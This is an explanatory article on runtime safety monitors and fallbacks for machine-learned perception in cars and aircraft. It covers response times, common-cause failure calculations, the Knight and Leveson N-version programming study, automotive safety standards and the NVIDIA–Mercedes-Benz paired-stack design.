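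A car that brakes suddenly can't stop the traffic behind it in the same way. Suppose another car follows 20 m behind, also at 20 m/s, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 6 m/s², the second hits the first at a closing speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h). If the first car brakes at only 3 m/s², the driver behind can avoid hitting it, but the first car needs 67 m to stop. That is almost exactly the distance left after the 13 m in the table, so a fast alarm can make gentler braking possible.

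The monitor may also be unable to tell whether braking is necessary. Electronic Design's *4D Radar Advances* describes a radar that can't measure height and so can't distinguish a bridge over the road from a barrier across it. The car must either brake for bridges or risk ignoring barriers. This problem is real, although the article promotes radar that does measure height.

**Handing control to the driver** takes more time. In the truck example, the driver has at most 1.7 seconds to understand the alarm and press the brake. A driver who takes 3 seconds hits the truck at about 64 km/h. A handover therefore suits problems that develop slowly, such as when the car is approaching a type of road the system can't handle. When the perception system misses a truck, the car has to start braking while it alerts the driver.

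**Switching to a simpler perception system** keeps the car moving, but the simpler system must already be running because it can't measure another car's speed from a single frame. If each position may be wrong by 0.2 m, a speed calculated from two positions 0.1 seconds apart can be wrong by 4 m/s. If they are one second apart, the possible error falls to 0.4 m/s. The two systems may also disagree slightly about the centre of the lane. A sudden 0.5 m correction at motorway speed could unsettle the car, so the software has to spread it over a few seconds, during which the car still partly follows the rejected output.

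**Replacing a display symbol** is less drastic, but a false brake warning could make a driver stop on a motorway. A text message also takes time to read, and at 30 m/s the car travels 60 m during a two-second glance. If the panel has failed, the replacement symbol won't appear, so a critical warning may need a sound from a separate speaker.

An aircraft on a landing approach can't stop, so its fallback may be a go-around, in which it abandons the approach, climbs and tries again. On a 3° approach at 70 m/s, it descends 3.7 m every second. If the monitor takes 2 seconds to confirm an error, and the crew and engines take 5 seconds to turn the descent into a climb, the aircraft could lose up to 26 m. An error that begins when the aircraft is 15 m above the runway would leave too little height. A go-around also uses fuel and returns the aircraft to the surrounding traffic. If fog caused the alarm,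 it may cause another on the next approach.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) scores monitors for vision-based landing on the safety gained, the hazard remaining and the availability lost, the three measures proposed in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022). One combination of monitors checked the operating conditions and looked for unfamiliar images, a task that usually takes a learned monitor. On the study's scale, it reduced the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, with an availability loss of 0.275. Much of that loss came from rejecting foggy or noisy images that the network could handle. These figures aren't go-around rates, because one rejected image needn't end an approach. A long run of rejections, though, would leave the crew little choice except to go around.

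### The cost of a shared cause

Suppose a perception system has one hazardous failure every 10,000 hours. If its monitor misses 1% of these failures and the fallback always works, one failure per million hours goes unhandled.

Now suppose that 5% of perception failures have a cause that also disables the monitor. Of the 100 failures, 5 get through for this reason. The monitor misses 1% of the other 95, which adds 0.95, so the total is about 6 per million hours. In general, for a perception failure rate λ, a miss rate m and a shared fraction β, the combined rate is

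λ × [β + (1 − β)m].

| Monitor's own miss rate | Failures that also disable the monitor | Combined failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 1.0 |
| 1% | 5% | 6.0 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5.1 |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1.1 |

With a shared fraction of 5%, the monitor reduces the original failure rate by a factor of about 17, far less than the factor of 100 expected from its miss rate alone. Making the monitor ten times better would hardly help, because even a perfect monitor would leave 5 failures per million hours.

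The calculation treats every failure as equally harmful. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* criticises an older measure, checker coverage, for similarly assuming that an output is either a success or a failure and that this alone determines the hazard. The formula also leaves out failures of the fallback. If the fallback fails after 2% of correct alarms, this adds almost 2 failures per million hours.

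It is hard to show that the shared fraction is small. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.1%, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 independent perception failures, none of which also disabled the monitor. At one failure per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven 300 hours a year, could collect this in a year, but a software update during that time might change the fraction. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly conclude that, at very high levels of reliability, no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

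A monitor can also fail long before anyone needs it. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes a latent fault as one that neither a safety mechanism nor the driver notices within a set time. Suppose a monitor fails silently about once in 20,000 hours. If a garage tests it every 400 hours, a fault lasts 200 hours on average before a test finds it, so the monitor is out of action about 1% of the time. This downtime roughly doubles the 1% miss rate. A self-test at the start of each one-hour trip reduces the downtime to about 0.0025%.

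### Where shared causes come from

Using a different algorithm for the monitor removes only some of the causes that it could share with the network.

| Shared item | How both can fail | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Mud covers the camera that both use | A different type of sensor in another place |
| Map | Both follow a lane that road workers have moved | A check of the map against current sensor data |
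| Clock | A 0.1-second error misplaces an obstacle by 2 m at 20 m/s in both calculations | A second clock and a limit on the age of data |
| Power supply | Both computers shut down | Separate supplies, and brakes that respond to the loss of a signal |
| Specification | Neither design allows for a wet road | A separate hazard analysis |
| Development team | The same engineer assumes in both programs that trucks are upright | A second team and an outside review |

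Duplicating the hardware doesn't help with the last two. A second team may not help enough either if it works from the same specification or finds the same parts of the problem difficult.

### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In a study published in 1986, Knight and Leveson tested how far programmers working separately avoid making the same mistakes. Students at two US universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers accepted each program only after it passed its own set of 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

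The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But more than one program failed on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the individual failure rates imply that more than one program would have failed on only about 127 inputs.

The overlap varied widely between pairs. Version 25 failed 97 times, and version 3, written at the other university, failed on 94 of the same inputs. Version 3 failed on only 0.23% of all inputs, so using that figure as its miss rate when checking version 25 would have greatly underestimated the true rate. Version 24 failed 260 times, but never on the same input as any of the nine programs from the other university.

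These figures don't show exactly how often a comparison would have missed an error. Each program produced 241 results per input, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any was wrong. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input with different wrong answers, which a comparison would detect.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For instance, when checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one programmer remembered that the angle between them could be 0° but forgot that it could be 180°. One of these programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson attribute this to a gap in the programmers' understanding of geometry, not to the specification. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones.

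The study covers a single problem and programs of 327 to 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers were inexperienced, though the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. Knight and Leveson say their result may not extend to other applications and doesn't mean that multiple versions are useless. Supporters of the method criticised the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of the critics described it inaccurately.

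### What the result means for a learned network and a hand-written rule

The experiment didn't include a neural network, so it doesn't show how often a network and a geometric rule fail together. All 27 programs solved the same full problem, whereas a monitor usually checks one simpler property by a different method. A network also won't omit the 180° case in the way that a programmer does. The failures of a network and a monitor could therefore overlap much less than those of the student programs did.

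The network and the monitor could still often fail together if the same scenes are difficult for both. Suppose that 1% of scenes contain something like a low, dark obstacle in heavy rain, and that the network and the monitor fail independently within each type of scene.

| Scenes | Network misses | Monitor misses | Contribution to double misses, per million scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (99%) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 5 |
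| Difficult (1%) | 10% | 50% | 500 |

Overall, the network misses about 0.2% of obstacles and the monitor about 1%. Multiplying these rates predicts 20 double misses per million scenes, but the true number is about 505, because the monitor misses a quarter of the obstacles that the network misses. This happens even though the two share no code and no faulty part. Measuring the monitor's miss rate on obstacles the network misses avoids this error and also captures any shared causes that occur in the test.

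The question has become more urgent because language models can now write programs cheaply. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. If the same language model writes all the versions, or both a monitor and the software it checks, its typical mistakes could become another shared cause of failure.

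### What automotive standards ask for

ISO 26262 calls for a dependent failure analysis when a design relies on independence. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* describes this as a search for single events or causes that could defeat the required independence and violate a safety requirement. The analysis covers common-cause failures and cascading failures. In a cascading failure, one element's fault makes another fail, as when an overloaded network takes so much processor time that the monitor misses its deadline.

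ISO's non-binding guidelines to the standard illustrate independence with an airbag that must not fire without a crash. The design could use two independent accelerometers that point in different directions and two independent firing circuits, with the airbag firing only if both circuits close. One faulty accelerometer then can't fire the airbag, but a fault in either channel can prevent it from firing. If each channel independently fails to respond in 1 crash in 1,000, the airbag fails in almost 2 in 1,000. Similarly, a car that brakes only when two monitors agree won't brake if either one misses the hazard.

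Some designers claim no safety credit for the learned component. Abdul Karim (2026), in *AI-Enhanced Functional Safety in ADAS Controllers*, uses a learned model to predict faults in a driver-assistance controller but doesn't count it as an ISO 26262 safety mechanism. A deterministic "safety shell" makes every safety decision. The designers therefore don't have to prove that the model is reliable, but the shell must be good enough on its own. They must also still analyse a network's mistakes under ISO 21448, even if they rate it QM (quality management).

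ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. UL 4600 covers autonomous products and centres on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for SAE Levels 3 to 5, at which the driver does not have to supervise constantly. It presents UL 4600 and ISO 5083 as complements to those two standards.

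A convincing safety case for the truck monitor would have to justify each number in the response-time table. It would also need the monitor's miss rate on the network's own failures, the list of shared causes of failure, and the interval between self-tests. A certificate for the monitor's software would support only part of this case, because a correctly written monitor can still rely on the same blinded sensor as the network.

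### AI radar perception with a deterministic supervisor

Jain (2026), in *Harmonizing Generative AI and ISO 26262 for Safe and Intelligent ADAS Systems*, studied an architecture that places learned radar perception under deterministic supervision. The experiment used the CARLA simulator and a radar sensor model to compare a conventional radar pipeline with an AI-enhanced one in normal and degraded conditions.

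In adverse conditions, the AI-enhanced pipeline had better recall (the share of real objects it found) and a better F1 score, which combines recall with precision. It also produced moderately more false positives. In an invented example with 100 real objects, the conventional pipeline finds 70 and reports 5 that don't exist, while the AI pipeline finds 85 and reports 10 that don't exist. The F1 score rises from 0.80 to 0.87, but the number of false objects doubles. If the car brakes for each false object, it makes twice as many needless stops.

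Jain recommends limiting the AI through confidence gating (ignoring detections below a set confidence), deterministic supervision and scenario-based validation. The measured gain comes from comparing two perception pipelines, so it is evidence for the AI but doesn't show whether the supervisor helps. Testing that would require running the AI pipeline with and without the supervisor and counting the missed objects and needless stops in each case. Jain also says the findings are preliminary and limited to simulation.

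### Paired systems in production cars

NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz have built a paired system for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA says that an end-to-end AI stack in its DRIVE AV software does the core driving, while a "parallel classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive, writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy extends across sensing, planning and execution.

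Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026), which covers NVIDIA's January 2026 presentation, lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the design's parts. According to Tech Defused's report on the same presentation, this evaluator selects which of the two stacks is active at any moment, and the second stack is fully traceable. That would make the design a form of Simplex, with the evaluator as the switch.

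It is less clear how much of the second stack is non-learned. Self Driving Cars 360, in what appears to be a repost of company text, describes the guardrails as deterministic and rule-based but also includes "world model perception" in the same layer. If that perception is learned, the guardrails apply hand-written rules to the output of a learned model. The stacks may also share sensors. Bierenkoven, in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, lists ten cameras, five radars and 12 ultrasonic sensors in the cars, but no lidar.

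The best independent evidence is about the whole car. Euro NCAP (2026), the European crash-test programme, named the CLA its Best Performer of 2025. Euro NCAP's *Mercedes-Benz CLA* (2025) gives it 93% for protecting vulnerable road users and 85% for Safety Assist. These categories cover functions such as emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance. High scores show that these functions work well in Euro NCAP's tests, but they don't show whether the classical stack would catch a dangerous plan from the AI stack.

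Kani also reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process and that TÜV Rheinland completed a safety assessment of DRIVE AV under United Nations requirements for complex electronic systems. He adds that the operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to ASIL D. A reliable operating system supports both stacks, but it doesn't ensure that their driving decisions are correct.

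Journalists have tried the system in traffic. On a 45-minute drive through San Francisco, Bierenkoven had to take over at a construction zone but found that the car coped well with a double-parked truck and a scooter rider who cut in front. La Rocco reports in *MB.Drive Assist Pro in Berlin* that the car once turned right so assertively that a cyclist had to swerve around it, although nobody had to take over. Such short drives can't measure failures that occur once in thousands of hours, and a passenger can't see which stack is in control.

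A human supervised both drives, because this is a Level 2 system and the driver must watch the road throughout. The driver is therefore the last fallback, subject to the time limits described above. The system is only beginning to reach customers. Bierenkoven says early access starts in December 2026 for selected owners in California, with the rest of the US following in spring 2027, while La Rocco says the system has already launched in North America.

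According to NVIDIA's product description, the end-to-end stack runs the company's Alpamayo model. Cercola and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1.5 without a second stack, so their results don't give a failure rate for the CLA. A direct test would feed safe and unsafe Alpamayo plans to the complete system and measure how many unsafe plans the classical stack stops, how quickly it stops them, and how often it rejects safe ones. Kani reports no test of this kind.
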